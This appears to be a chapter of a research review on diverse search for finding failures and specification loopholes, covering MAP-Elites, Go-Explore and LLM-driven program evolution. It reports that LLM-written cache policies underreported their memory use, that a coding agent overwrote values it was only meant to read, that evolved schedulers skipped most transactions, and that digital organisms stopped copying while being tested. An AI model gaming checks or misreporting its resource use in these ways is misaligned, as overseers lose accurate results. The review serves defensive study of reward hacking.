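Software testers have compared diverse search with random sampling more thoroughly, but they were looking for failures rather than loopholes. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) searched for starting situations in which already-trained policies failed. A failure meant that the robot fell, the spacecraft crashed or the taxi hit a wall. The test already catches such failures, whereas a loophole passes the test. The search also varied only the situation, not the policy. For example, if a parcel robot always carries its parcel, a search through different gardens can find one where it trips but cannot make it throw the parcel.

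The work is still useful for judging diverse search because random testing, like repeated runs of one optimizer, is a simple baseline that a more complex method should beat. Mazouni and colleagues used novelty search and MAP-Elites, with two numbers describing how the policy behaved. In the Lunar Lander task, for example, these were the spacecraft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touched the ground. MAP-Elites treated a low total reward as high quality, which steered it toward failures. The researchers also tested MDPFuzz, a specialized program that favors situations leading to unfamiliar sequences of events. Each method had 5,000 tests per run and ten runs per task.

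| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking over obstacles (Bipedal Walker) | 30% more | 56% more | 17% more |
| Landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) | Up to 206% more | Up to 152% more | About the same |
| Collecting a passenger (Taxi) | Up to 12% more | 23% fewer | 27% fewer |

The table gives the number of failures found, compared with random testing. On the Taxi task, novelty search found fewer failures than picking situations at random. Its results also varied a lot between runs. MAP-Elites was the only method that beat random testing on all three tasks.

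Finding more failures did not always mean finding more kinds of failure. Mazouni and colleagues also counted the descriptor cells that contained at least one failure. On Lunar Lander, MAP-Elites filled 189 percent more of these cells than random testing, and novelty search filled 138 percent more. On the other two tasks, there was no significant difference, even though novelty search found 56 percent more failures in the walking robot.

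A second measure of variety, based on where each run ended, gave a different result. On Lunar Lander, failures found by the two diverse searches ended in states up to 30 percent closer together than failures found by random testing. Mazouni and colleagues think the spacecraft first touched down in many places and then slid into the same edge of the landscape. The descriptor recorded the first touch, so these crashes counted as varied in the archive.

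They then repeated the walking task with four pairs of hand-made measurements, including the angle of the robot's body, the force on its joints, and how often both feet left the ground. MAP-Elites found between 11.5 and 30 percent more failures than random testing, depending on the pair. Novelty search found between 20 percent fewer and 90 percent more. MAP-Elites is therefore the safer choice for someone who does not know what to measure. Mazouni and colleagues attribute its consistency to its use of the reward, which guides the search when the measurements do not. A pass-or-fail reward would guide it much less.

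### A region that the archive missed

Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested the same MAP-Elites method on four policies that each failed only 56 to 226 times in 100,000 random tests. They compared several methods with one of their own, Prior Random Testing, which spreads its tests evenly over all starting situations, giving priority to those a person would expect to be hardest. In the Cart Pole task, where a cart must balance a pole, the hardest starts have the cart far from the center and already moving. The table gives the average number of tests each method needed to find its first failure, over 20 repetitions.

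| Task | Prior Random Testing | MAP-Elites | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 63 | 1,617 | 492 |
| Lunar Lander | 70 | 567 | 533 |
| Mountain Car | 444 | 656 | 2,177 |
| Humanoid | 525 | 1,789 | 1,261 |

MAP-Elites was slower than random testing on three of the four tasks, and Cart Pole shows why. Every successful run earns the same reward, so the reward can't guide the search toward a failure until it has found one. A search for loopholes in a pass-or-fail specification has the same problem. In Mountain Car, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, low rewards surround the situations in which the policy fails, and MAP-Elites found a failure in less than a third of the tests that random testing needed.

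Random testing took roughly as many tests to find a failure as the repeated-run formula predicts. An event with probability p takes 1/p tests to occur on average. Cart Pole had 226 failures in 100,000 tests, which gives an average wait of 442 tests, close to the 492 that Lin and colleagues measured.

After finding a failure, MAP-Elites found many more by making small changes to the situations that had already caused one. But it missed a whole group of Cart Pole failures, in which the cart starts at the far left and is not moving. Lin and colleagues report that even more tests would be unlikely to uncover them. This is consistent with the earlier finding that MAP-Elites finds more failures in total, since a search can produce hundreds of failures around the first one without reaching another region.

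The comparison somewhat disadvantages MAP-Elites. Lin and colleagues had no published settings for it on three of the four tasks, so they adapted those from the Taxi task. Measuring the time to the first failure also gives MAP-Elites no credit for its main strength, building on what it has already found. Prior Random Testing benefits from a person's idea of where the policy will fail. It did less well on Mountain Car, where the failures were not quite where Lin and colleagues had expected. Someone looking for loopholes seldom has such an idea, although the advice to test extreme values first may still be worth following.

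*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) found similar results in an independent comparison. It ran random testing and five published methods, including the one from Mazouni and colleagues, under the same conditions on three tasks of increasing difficulty. On simple tasks, random testing found more crashes, and more varied ones, with less effort than many of the published methods. Guided search became more important on harder tasks, such as driving a simulated car through city traffic. The methods that found crashes fastest tended to find less varied ones. Kang and colleagues point out that researchers often leave random testing out of their comparisons, which makes it hard to tell how much a new method adds.

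### Different inputs and different behavior

These studies reach different results partly because they measure different kinds of variety. Lin and colleagues measured how widely the starting situations were spread, and MAP-Elites did much worse than random testing by this measure on all four tasks. But MAP-Elites spreads its solutions over behavior, so its archive need not include many different starts that make the pole fall in the same way. The missing Cart Pole region could contain a new kind of failure or only a familiar one from an unfamiliar start, and the spread of starting situations doesn't show which.

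*The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) measures both kinds. It sorts failures into clusters twice, once by the situation that the policy faced (input diversity) and once by what the policy then did (output diversity). For each sorting, it reports how many clusters contain at least one failure and how evenly the failures are spread among them, using entropy:

H = −Σ qⱼ ln qⱼ

where qⱼ is the share of failures in cluster j. If ten failures fall into five clusters, with two in each, H is 1.61. If six of the ten are in one cluster and the other four clusters have one each, H is 1.23. Both cases cover five clusters, but the second is more repetitive.

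When the search is for a policy rather than a situation, the input is the policy's parameters. The 20 hockey runs produced 20 networks, presumably with very different parameters, but only two ways to score. Repeated runs look excellent when judged by input diversity, so an owner comparing them with a diverse search should count distinct behaviors, not distinct solutions or seeds.

Even within one search, the number of solutions can greatly overstate their variety. *DreamTest* (2026) uses a learned model of the environment to predict where a policy will fail, then checks the most promising cases in the real simulator. On a driving task, an evolutionary search guided by this model returned an average of 36.8 failures per run, but 33.0 were exact repeats and the other 3.8 covered an average of only 1.1 clusters of behavior. Ranking the candidates with the same model, without the evolutionary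 search, gave 12.2 new failures in 4.8 clusters. The evolutionary search also covered more clusters when the model was less accurate, probably because the model's errors pushed it away from the failures it kept returning to. This is the same effect as with the parcel robot, where a weaker optimizer was more likely to return the throw.

Sorting by behavior can help even when the candidates come from an ordinary search. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) collected difficult starting situations for four simplified Atari games. They scored each situation by the share of 15 trained policies that failed in it, provided at least one succeeded. They built one collection from the 2,500 highest scorers and another from the highest scorer in each cell of a grid. The grid's two measurements, which would work for almost any game, were how much the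 15 policies differed in what they observed and how sure they were of their actions at the start.

To compare the collections, they played 20 other policies from each situation and counted the different game states that came up per situation.

| Game | Highest scorers | Best in each cell |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 10.6 | 15.0 |
| Breakout | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| Seaquest | 11.3 | 16.2 |
| Space Invaders | 2.3 | 30.9 |

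The grid gave more variety in three of the four games, with a very large difference in Space Invaders. In Breakout, which has only three actions and no randomness, the highest scorers were slightly more varied than the grid. Betten and colleagues suggest that the two measurements may not suit Breakout, or that the game leaves little room for variety.

Repeated sampling does better when each sample is likely to differ from the last, as with a language model that gives varied answers to the same question. Moussa and colleagues replaced the archive solutions they used in training with independent samples from the same model, at the same generation budget. The resulting model produced 7.4 distinct correct database queries per question, about four-fifths of the 9.1 produced by the model trained with the archive.

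## Evolving programs with language models

A language model can also replace random mutation in a search, because it can read a stored program and write a changed version that still runs. AlphaEvolve, Google's system for finding new mathematical results, works this way, as do open-source systems such as OpenEvolve. These systems are useful for studying loopholes because the specification is itself a program, called an evaluator or verifier, and several teams have published what happened when theirs had a gap.

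### How AlphaEvolve works

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, describe a loop with five steps:

1. Start with a few simple programs and score each one with the evaluator.
2. Put some of the better-scoring programs in a prompt, along with any advice from the user.
3. Ask the language model for changed versions.
4. Run and score the new programs, and keep the higher-scoring ones.
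5. Return to step 2.

They tried the system on 67 mathematical problems, most of which involve finding an object, such as a function or an arrangement of points, that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible. In the mode they used most, the evolving programs are search procedures. Each gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far, and is scored on the best object it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates. Both the search over programs and the search inside each program can exploit any gap in the verifier.

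AlphaEvolve is only partly quality-diversity search. It borrows from MAP-Elites, and OpenEvolve combines an archive with islands, which are populations that evolve separately. The archive and islands keep one successful program from taking over too early. But the user usually wants a single record-breaking object, so the stored variety is a means to a higher score. A loophole with a middling score will go unnoticed unless someone also looks at the lower-scoring programs.

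### Verifiers that accepted impossible answers

The first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried asks how strongly a function can overlap with shifted copies of itself. For a function f that is never negative, the score is

score(f) = min over 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 of ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx / (∫ f(x) dx)²

Mathematicians had already proved that no function can score above 0.411. The researchers let AlphaEvolve propose any function and estimated the integrals from a finite number of points. The search always ended with a highly irregular function that made the estimates badly wrong and earned a score above the limit. The proven limit reveals the error here, but most specifications have no such limit. The researchers say they would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width, which leave much less room for such errors.

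They call this a "cheating phenomenon" and name some common causes. One is a verifier that checks a condition only at selected points when it must hold everywhere. Suppose a function must be positive between 0 and 1, and the verifier checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20πx) passes because it equals 1 at each of those points, even though it equals −1 halfway between them. Another is a setup that relies on answers from cheap, unreliable language models.

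Stricter verifiers take longer to run. For one problem, the researchers tried both a fast verifier that rounds its numbers and a slow one that calculates with exact fractions. For another, they scored polynomials at sampled points on a circle during the search, then checked the finished ones at more points. This second check takes little compute and can also reveal loopholes, because a solution whose score drops sharply under a finer check has probably exploited the coarse one.

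Some verifiers were sound but rewarded uninteresting answers. When the researchers looked for counterexamples to two conjectures, the search could easily settle on known solutions that only matched the conjectured limit. They penalized any proposal that resembled those solutions, much as RAID withheld the reward for known hockey strategies, but found no counterexample.

In another experiment, AlphaEvolve's failure to reach an expected limit revealed a mistake in the researchers' own analysis. They thought they knew exactly which pairs of constants make a certain inequality true for every polynomial whose roots sum to zero. They asked AlphaEvolve for polynomials that would rule out all the other pairs, and to their surprise it could not rule out some pairs just beyond their boundary. Part of that boundary required the roots to be real and equal in size, and they had overlooked that five roots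 that are each 1 or −1 cannot sum to zero. Another mathematician later proved the two corrected inequalities that the experiment suggested.

### Caches that hid their memory use

A cache is a small, fast store of recently used data, and an eviction policy decides what to discard when the cache is full. *VULCAN* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) used the language model Claude Opus 4.5 to write fifty eviction policies one after another, with some of the best earlier policies in each prompt. A simulator tested every policy on ten recorded workloads. Each policy had to report how many bytes of metadata it kept about each stored object, so the simulator could count them against the memory budget.

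All fifty policies underreported their memory use. The search appeared to improve by 3 to 5.1 percent on the simplest policy, which discards the oldest object first, but part of the gain came from the unreported memory. For example, a policy that stores 20 unreported bytes of metadata for every 400-byte object uses 5 percent more memory than the policies it is compared with.

Since the fault appeared in every policy, it probably came from the model, and selection at most made it worse. An archive of these fifty policies would have a hard time exposing the fault, because it would contain no policy that reports correctly for comparison, and sorting the policies by the number of bytes they report would rely on the incorrect number. A useful descriptor would have to come from the simulator's measurement of memory.

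Dwivedula and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Claude Code, a programming agent that could read the simulator's code and run its own tests. Its ten policies beat the simplest policy by 36.4 to 46.8 percent, and none hid memory. But several, including the best, overwrote a value they were only supposed to read. The second-best policy also had a bug that released the same memory twice, in a removal routine the tests never called. Similarly, the web server repair that deleted POST requests passed its tests because they never made such requests.

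Vulcan's remedy is to let the model write only a short scoring function, while human-written code manages memory and removes items from the cache. A bad function can make the cache slow, but it cannot misreport the cache's memory use. Restricting the mathematical search to step functions works the same way. Such limits protect people who want a working result, but someone testing a specification would learn more by first running the search without them in an isolated simulator.

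### Three transactions out of 300

Oved, Pony and colleagues at IBM Research (2026) found a more extreme case while studying how to compare search methods. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, they tested OpenEvolve and two related systems, EvoX and AdaEvolve, on five tasks. They ran each system 40 times per task, for 200 iterations per run, using OpenAI's small model gpt-5-mini.

In one task, a program had to schedule three workloads of 100 transactions each so that they would finish quickly. Its score was

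score = 1,000,000 / (1 + makespan)

where the makespan is the time the schedule takes. The evaluator checked that each schedule was a valid ordering of the transactions it contained, but not that it contained all of them. A schedule with one transaction passes this check for the same reason that an empty list passes a test for sorted order. The table shows the best program from each system.

| System | Transactions scheduled | Makespan | Score |
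|---|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 3 of 300 | 46 | 21,277 |
| OpenEvolve | About 255 of 300 | About 200 | 4,973 |
| EvoX | 300 of 300 | 227 | 4,386 |

AdaEvolve's program scheduled one transaction from each workload and skipped the other 99, which gave it a suspiciously high score. OpenEvolve's program dropped about 45 transactions from a single workload and scored only 13 percent more than the legitimate scheduler. That gain looks like ordinary progress, so this exploit is more likely to reach a published table.

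Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the extreme version of the exploit. Oved and colleagues note that researchers usually run such a system one to three times. If 5 percent of runs find the exploit, three runs have only about a 14 percent chance of finding it. The runs that found it did so early, since AdaEvolve's expected best score on this task stopped rising after 40 iterations. With a budget of 8,000 programs, 200 runs of 40 iterations might therefore work better than 40 runs of 200. At the same rate, the short runs would find the exploit about ten times instead of twice.

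The best way to divide a budget varied, however. On the PRISM task, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22 iterations. The ranking of the systems also changed with the number of runs. On Cloudcast, another task, EvoX came last when each system had one run and first when each had 40. Comparing single runs can therefore lead to choosing the wrong system, as well as missing the exploit.

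### Sixty-nine versions of one exploit

In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, the same team (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) then audited the evaluators by checking whether the winning programs from the 600 runs on the five tasks had actually done what the tasks required. They also had gpt-5-mini write 8,000 independent programs per task from the task description alone.

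Three of the five evaluators accepted programs that skipped most of the work. Besides the scheduler's evaluator, the one for Cloudcast, which plans how to send data to many places cheaply, accepted plans that sent nothing. The one for PRISM, which assigns work to servers running language models, accepted programs that answered 2 percent of requests. Such a program scored highest in 22 of the 120 PRISM runs, although a filter on the success rate kept these programs out of the results. The audit found no exploits in the two mathematical tasks, where the evaluators checked the finished object in full.

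Cloudcast had a second gap where, as with the caches, the evaluator relied on a number supplied by the program it was testing. The simulator calculated the price of a plan from network data that the program submitted, so some plans delivered everything but appeared to cost a fraction of the true price. Rerunning such a program gives the same false price, and the researchers found the trick only by comparing the submitted network with the real one.

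Feedback from the evaluator seems to have helped the search find the scheduling exploit. AdaEvolve's best score was 5.06 times that of independent sampling, so the best independent samples must have scored about 4,200. That suggests none of the 8,000 found the extreme exploit. Feedback likely helped because the exploit can grow in small steps. A program that drops a few transactions scores slightly higher than one that schedules them all, so it appears in later prompts, and the model's next version can drop more. OpenEvolve's program, with about 45 transactions missing, may have been an intermediate stage of this process. Selecting for score alone can therefore find a high-scoring exploit that independent attempts miss.

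Selection then spread the exploit. In the worst scheduling run, the 69 highest-ranked distinct programs used it, and more than a third of the programs in the run had reached the exploit's score. In three runs, the exploit filled the whole upper part of the archive, so the researchers had to leave those runs out of the corrected comparison.

The 69 programs had different code but behaved the same way. Such an archive would be little help to an owner looking for a second loophole, since much of the search would have gone into rewriting the first. The exploit would also replace honest schedulers in any cell they shared, because honest schedulers score about a fifth as much.

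The number of transactions scheduled would be a better descriptor. With ten transactions per cell, the three programs in the table would fall into different cells. The archive would keep one copy each of the extreme exploit, the milder exploit and the honest scheduler, and the owner could see that programs score higher when they schedule fewer transactions. Listing what the specification leaves out, as described earlier, would suggest this descriptor, because the evaluator measured order and time but never counted the transactions. With a bad descriptor, the archive can multiply an exploit just as a plain optimizer would.

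### Paying for the search in tokens

A search that edits stored programs uses more compute per attempt than independent sampling. Each of its prompts contains the program to be edited and part of the archive, and both grow during a run, while a prompt for an independent sample contains only the task. Oved and colleagues found that evolution used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) per new program, depending on the task and the system, while independent sampling used between 4,100 and 6,000 per sample. At 5,000 tokens per sample and 23,000 per evolved program, 40 million tokens would produce 8,000 samples but only about 1,700 evolved programs.

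Researchers usually compare evolution with independent sampling by giving both the same number of programs, which on average gives evolution about six times as much compute. The table shows how the comparison changes at equal tokens, after the audit. Each figure is evolution's best score divided by that of independent sampling, as a range over the three systems.

| Task | Equal programs | Equal tokens |
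|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn (placing points in a triangle) | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Cloudcast | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| PRISM | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At equal tokens, evolution won by 5 percent or less in 11 of the 15 task-system pairings and came out slightly behind in one. The other three pairings, all on Heilbronn, had margins of 23 to 28 percent. The audit changed the results far more than counting tokens instead of programs did. On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve's lead stayed at 5.06 under token counting because the exploit came so early, but fell to 1.02 when solutions had to include every transaction.

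The comparison somewhat favors sampling because the researchers could compare the methods only up to the cost of their 8,000 samples, about a fifth of what the evolutionary runs spent. By then, sampling had nearly stopped improving on most tasks, while evolution was still improving. The result also depends on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the two mathematical tasks gave a similar split. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the other three tasks, evolution led by 30 percent on average, and by 53 to 59 percent on Cloudcast.

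These figures cover only the best score, not the number of distinct strategies, which Moussa and colleagues counted for database queries. An owner who wants to know whether evolution finds loopholes that sampling misses should also count the tokens each method uses. On transaction scheduling, evolution found one loophole that sampling missed even with tokens counted. Sampling has the advantage that its samples are independent, so it can't fill up with copies of an earlier exploit.

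### Different models as a source of variety

Independent samples from one model still share its tendencies, as the fifty caches showed. *DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) tested whether several models find more varied programs than one. It used Core War, a game in which small programs called warriors try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. A warrior scores well by surviving while its opponents die.

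This is full quality-diversity search, in which language models write the mutations for MAP-Elites. The two measurements are a warrior's code length multiplied by its average survival time, and the share of the computer's memory that it touches. In 90 percent of steps, a model edits a warrior from the archive, and in the rest it writes a new one. At the end of each round, the best warrior joins the opponents for later rounds.

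The researchers compared a single search that made 250 model calls per round with two setups that each ran four parallel searches of 62 calls. One setup used four copies of the same model, and the other used four different models (GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5). The parallel searches exchanged their best warriors, and the researchers merged the four archives at the end.

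| Arrangement | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|
| One search | 63.0% | 20.46 |
| Four searches, same model | 59.0% | 29.85 |
| Four searches, different models | 80.6% | 45.90 |

Splitting the calls among different models raised coverage, but splitting them among four copies of one model did not. This may be because warriors received from another search landed in an empty cell more often when the models differed (42 to 48 percent of the time) than when all four searches used the same model (9 to 35 percent).

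The coverage result is better supported than the QD-score result. According to one chart caption in the paper, the four searches with the same model had the highest QD-score through the final round, which contradicts the table. The budgets were equal in model calls, but calls to different models can differ a lot in length and price. Core War has no intended strategy, so the experiment shows more kinds of warrior but provides no direct evidence about loopholes.

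Other results suggest that using a mixture of models could help find loopholes. The extreme scheduling exploit appeared with gpt-5-mini, but when Oved and colleagues repeated the task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 winning programs they checked scheduled every transaction. A team that tested its evaluator only with Gemini would have missed the flaw. Georgiev and colleagues found that runs with only their strongest model sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheaper one, perhaps because the weaker model suggests different approaches. Changing the model doesn't require guessing what the loophole looks like, so an owner without a good descriptor could start there.

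## Recognizing an unintended solution in a large archive

A diverse search helps an owner find a loophole only if somebody notices it among the stored solutions. *Robots that can adapt like animals* describes archives of about 13,000 ways of walking for a single six-legged robot. Each walk takes five seconds to watch, so watching a whole archive would take 18 hours. Most owners will watch only a small part, and whether they notice a loophole depends on how they choose that part.

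### The robot that walked on its elbows

Antoine Cully and his colleagues built these archives for their experiments with damaged robots. Each gait had 36 parameters, which set how far and when the robot's joints moved. The objective was the distance the robot covered in five simulated seconds.

The descriptor was the share of time each foot spent on the ground. A program checked for contact every 30 milliseconds and sorted each foot's share into one of five values (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1), which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. MAP-Elites simulated 40 million gaits per archive, which took about two weeks on a 16-core computer, and filled roughly 83 percent of the cells.

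One cell was for gaits in which no foot ever touches the ground. Lehman and colleagues report that the team thought this cell impossible to fill, but the search filled it. The researchers didn't understand how until they watched the video, which showed that the robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows with its feet in the air. It met the condition because the measurements left out the first few tenths of a second, before it had settled into its gait.

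Lehman and colleagues treat the gait as legitimate, but the physical robot carried a depth camera on its back to estimate its speed, and this gait would put the camera underneath the robot. An engineer who needed the camera might well call the gait a loophole.

The descriptor kept the elbow gait from having to compete with faster upright gaits, and it gave the gait coordinates that looked wrong to anyone who knew how robots walk. The researchers also built archives with another descriptor, which recorded how often each of three body angles was positive and how often negative, but not how large the angle was. In such an archive, a robot on its back could share a cell with an upright robot that leaned slightly to one side. A faster gait could then have replaced the elbow gait, and even if none had, the elbow gait's coordinates would have looked ordinary.

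### The gripper that could not open

Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites to find many ways for a robot arm to move a small box, with the goal of reaching as many places on a table as possible. With a working gripper, the arm learned to push the box, grasp it, and throw it into a basket. Lehman and colleagues also describe this experiment.

The researchers then disabled the gripper so it could not open or close. They expected the arm to push the box clumsily to only a few positions. Instead, the arm pushed the box toward its base, drew the gripper back, and swept it quickly across the table. The impact forced the fingers apart, and they closed firmly on the box. The arm could then carry the box to a wide range of positions.

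A gripper that can't grasp should fill many fewer cells of the map than a working one, so a well-filled map was a sign that the arm had found a way to grasp.

### Listing the cells that should be empty

In both cases, the researchers had a belief about which descriptor values were possible, and no idea of the trick that would prove them wrong. An owner can use such beliefs deliberately:

1. Before the search, mark the cells that no acceptable solution should be able to fill. For the other cells, estimate the highest score that an acceptable solution could reach.
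2. Run the search.
3. Rerun any elite that fills a marked cell or beats its estimate, to rule out a lucky evaluation. Check its exact measurements too, since a cell labeled 0 may include small values above 0.
4. Watch the elites that remain.

The parcel robot shows how this can expose a loophole the owner has not imagined. Suppose the owner knows only about carrying and can think of only one way to lower the contact share, which is to wait first. The owner's estimates are then the scores worked out earlier for the ordinary carry and the carries that wait, and 0 for the lowest cell, because the wait there would be too long.

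| Contact share | Owner's estimate of the best score | Best score found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The middle cell beats its estimate by 0.15, so the owner watches that one elite and sees it throw. Making the estimates required some knowledge of carrying but none of throwing.

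The list should exist before the search starts, as a guard against hindsight bias.

Some cells are mathematically impossible to fill. With the body-angle descriptor, for example, a robot can't have the same angle positive all the time and negative all the time. Only a fault in the measuring code could fill such a cell, so checking that these cells are empty is an easy way to test the code.

Limits on scores are also useful if the program saves the runs that exceed them. When the real six-legged robot flipped over, its camera software sometimes reported that it had moved several meters. Cully and his colleagues therefore counted any distance above two meters or below zero as zero. An undamaged robot typically covered about 1.6 meters in the same five seconds. The rule made sense for robots that had to recover from damage, but someone looking for loopholes would want to see the runs it scored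 as zero.

### Loopholes in cells that should be full

The list can't expose a loophole whose descriptor values look normal. Suppose the robot walks along the near side of the flower bed with the parcel for 38 seconds, then tosses it across, taking 42 seconds in total. Its contact share is 0.90, which puts it in the same cell as the carry, but its score of 0.58 is too low to replace the carry there. A faster version that took 39 seconds would score 0.61 and replace it. That is only 0.01 above the owner's estimate of 0.60, a difference most people would attribute to a slightly faster walk.

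The list usually covers a small part of the grid as well. Suppose an engineer believes that the six-legged robot needs at least three feet to walk. No foot touches the ground in one cell, exactly one does in 24 cells, and exactly two do in 240. Watching an elite from each of these 265 cells would take 22 minutes instead of 18 hours. But the cells make up only 1.7 percent of the grid, and a gait that exploits a simulator fault while using all six feet normally would be outside them.

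A marked cell that stays empty doesn't confirm the owner's belief either, since a longer search might fill it.

### Removing something the intended solution needs

Someone who can't say which cells should be empty can remove something that every intended solution needs and run the search again, as Ecarlat and colleagues did when they disabled the robot's gripper. Every cell should then be empty, so any solution that still meets the objective is worth watching.

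The skip on the parcel robot's path did this by accident, because the robot could no longer carry the parcel and threw it instead. For the sorting program, the tester could stop candidates from reading the input. No real sorting program could then pass, but a program that returns an empty list still would.

This would also have caught a case that Lehman and colleagues describe from Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune. They evolved neural networks that had to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their input. The experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by doing the opposite of whatever had last earned a reward. These networks would still have done well if the researchers had hidden the objects.

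Disabling an ability that the intended solution needs won't reveal a loophole that depends on the same ability. It may also produce a trick that would otherwise be useless. A robot arm with a working gripper doesn't need to force its fingers open, so Ecarlat and colleagues learned more about the disabled arm than about the original one.

### What gave other tricks away

Many of the researchers who told their stories to Lehman and colleagues noticed something odd before they knew what it was.

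| Case | What looked wrong | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Krcah's jumping creatures, scored by how high their lowest block rose | Very tall bodies, and scores almost ten times higher | They fell over headfirst and swung the lowest block into the air |
| Ofria's digital organisms, with faster-copying mutants removed after a test | Copying speeds rose anyway | The organisms recognized the test's inputs and stopped copying themselves during it |
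| Moriarty and Miikkulainen's robot arm | Evolution took five times as long as before | The main motor was disabled, and the arm turned by whipping its elbow around |
| Hodjat's rules for forwarding a signal | Too few rules to do the job | The rules relied on the order in which the software evaluated them |
| Schoenauer's maps of underground rock | Nothing, until an expert looked | The layouts were chaotic piles that no geologist would accept |

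The jumping creatures were the only example in which the score helped reveal the unintended solution. The other clues were copying speed, search length and solution size, which researchers can easily record for every run. If they write down the values they expect, they can automatically check thousands of solutions against them.

Hodjat's team suspected a bug in the scoring, but they tested the rules on every possible input and found them correct. A review that flags unexpected results will produce false alarms like this one, and each takes time to resolve.

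Schoenauer's case is more worrying because the experimenters were delighted with the high scores and didn't know enough geology to be suspicious. A geologist saw the problem by looking at the layouts, so who reviews the results can matter as much as which results they review.

### Bugs in an Atari game

The Go-Explore algorithm keeps an archive of game situations instead of policies. In its simplest form, it shrinks each screen image and treats situations whose shrunken images look alike as one cell. It repeatedly returns to a stored situation, takes random actions from there, and saves any new cell it reaches. It also replaces a stored route to a cell when it finds one with a higher score, or a shorter one with the same score.

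Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) tested Go-Explore on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores rooms and collects keys and treasure. Of 100 runs, 57 completed the first level. In 51 of these, the highest-scoring route exploited a bug called the "treasure room curse". After a particular sequence of actions, the player can stay in the treasure room indefinitely and keep collecting gems worth 1,000 points each.

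An exploit at the top of 51 runs is easy to notice, and a published list of oddities in Atari games already included this one. Ecoffet and colleagues discarded the routes that triggered it, then used the best remaining ones to train a neural network, which would otherwise have learned from the exploit.

*First return, then explore* (2020), by the same team, describes two further bugs. The game's score rolls over once it passes a million, and the software that runs the game for researchers treated this as a penalty of a million points. The human record was 1.2 million, so passing a million should not have been penalized. A bug like this pushes good solutions down the ranking, and a review of only the highest scorers would miss it. An owner should therefore also look at cells that score far below expectations.

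The other bug stopped a player on its last life from reaching the next level. It mattered because one version of Go-Explore had learned to give up lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance faster. The researchers prevented this by ending each attempt at the first death. In the game Pitfall, however, they allowed the earlier version of Go-Explore to lose a life to skip a room's hazards.

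*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a previously undocumented bug in Montezuma's Revenge. If the player jumps from a rope toward a platform patrolled by a rolling skull and touches it while carrying a key, the game takes the key and awards points. Another key reappears in the first room after a while, so the player can repeat this forever without finishing the level.

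The researchers wrote a check that runs whenever the player gains points. It compares part of the screen with stored pictures of that room and looks for sudden movement near the rope. If the pictures match and there is sudden movement, the search abandons that attempt. This blocks one known exploit but can't find others. A more general check would list the places where the player should be able to earn points and flag points earned anywhere else.

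Some of their best policies also waited near the first room for the key to reappear instead of fetching keys from distant rooms. The researchers accepted this behavior because some levels require the first room's key more than once. The two strategies look alike, so a program that flagged repeated trips to the first room would have flagged both.

### Choosing which solutions to watch

An owner with no expectations to check still has to choose which solutions to watch, and a random sample will probably miss a rare loophole. If all 15,625 cells in the six-legged robot's archive are full and only one holds a loophole, a random sample of 128 gaits has a 0.8 percent chance of including it.

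Sampling by region of the grid is better at finding unusual combinations. Suppose the owner calls a foot's contact share low if it is 0 or 0.25 and high otherwise. The six feet then give 2⁶ = 64 regions, and watching two gaits from each takes about 11 minutes. The region where every foot has low contact contains 64 cells, so a loophole there has a 3 percent chance of being in the sample. The chance is only 0.3 percent in the region where every foot has high contact, which contains 729 cells. This approach samples sparse corners, such as the elbow gait's, more heavily than crowded regions.

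Extreme cells are a natural place to start if the reviewer understands what the measurements mean. Nikolaidis (2024), in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, gives the example of a robot arm cooking with a person who forgets to empty a pot of boiling water. The robot drops the pot because the stove is too far away for the arm to hold that weight. His archive sorts simulated situations by how rationally the person behaves and how far the pot is from the stove. A failure with a careful person and a nearby stove would deserve a closer look than one with a forgetful person and a distant stove, which is unsurprising once one has thought of it.

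To reduce repetition, a program can group solutions whose full records are similar, and the owner can watch one or two from each group. With the compression distance described earlier, all the waiting carries would form one group and the throw another, so the owner would need to watch only two runs. But if a group contains hundreds of runs, the owner will probably miss a brief trick in one of them.

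The same distance can rank solutions by how much they differ from a demonstration. The owner records a few proper deliveries, then watches the archive's solutions in order, starting with the one farthest from any recording. The throw would come near the top and the waiting carries near the bottom. The owner has to know what a good solution looks like, which is usually easier than imagining a bad one. However, an acceptable drag would also rank high, and a carry that drops a teacup would rank low.

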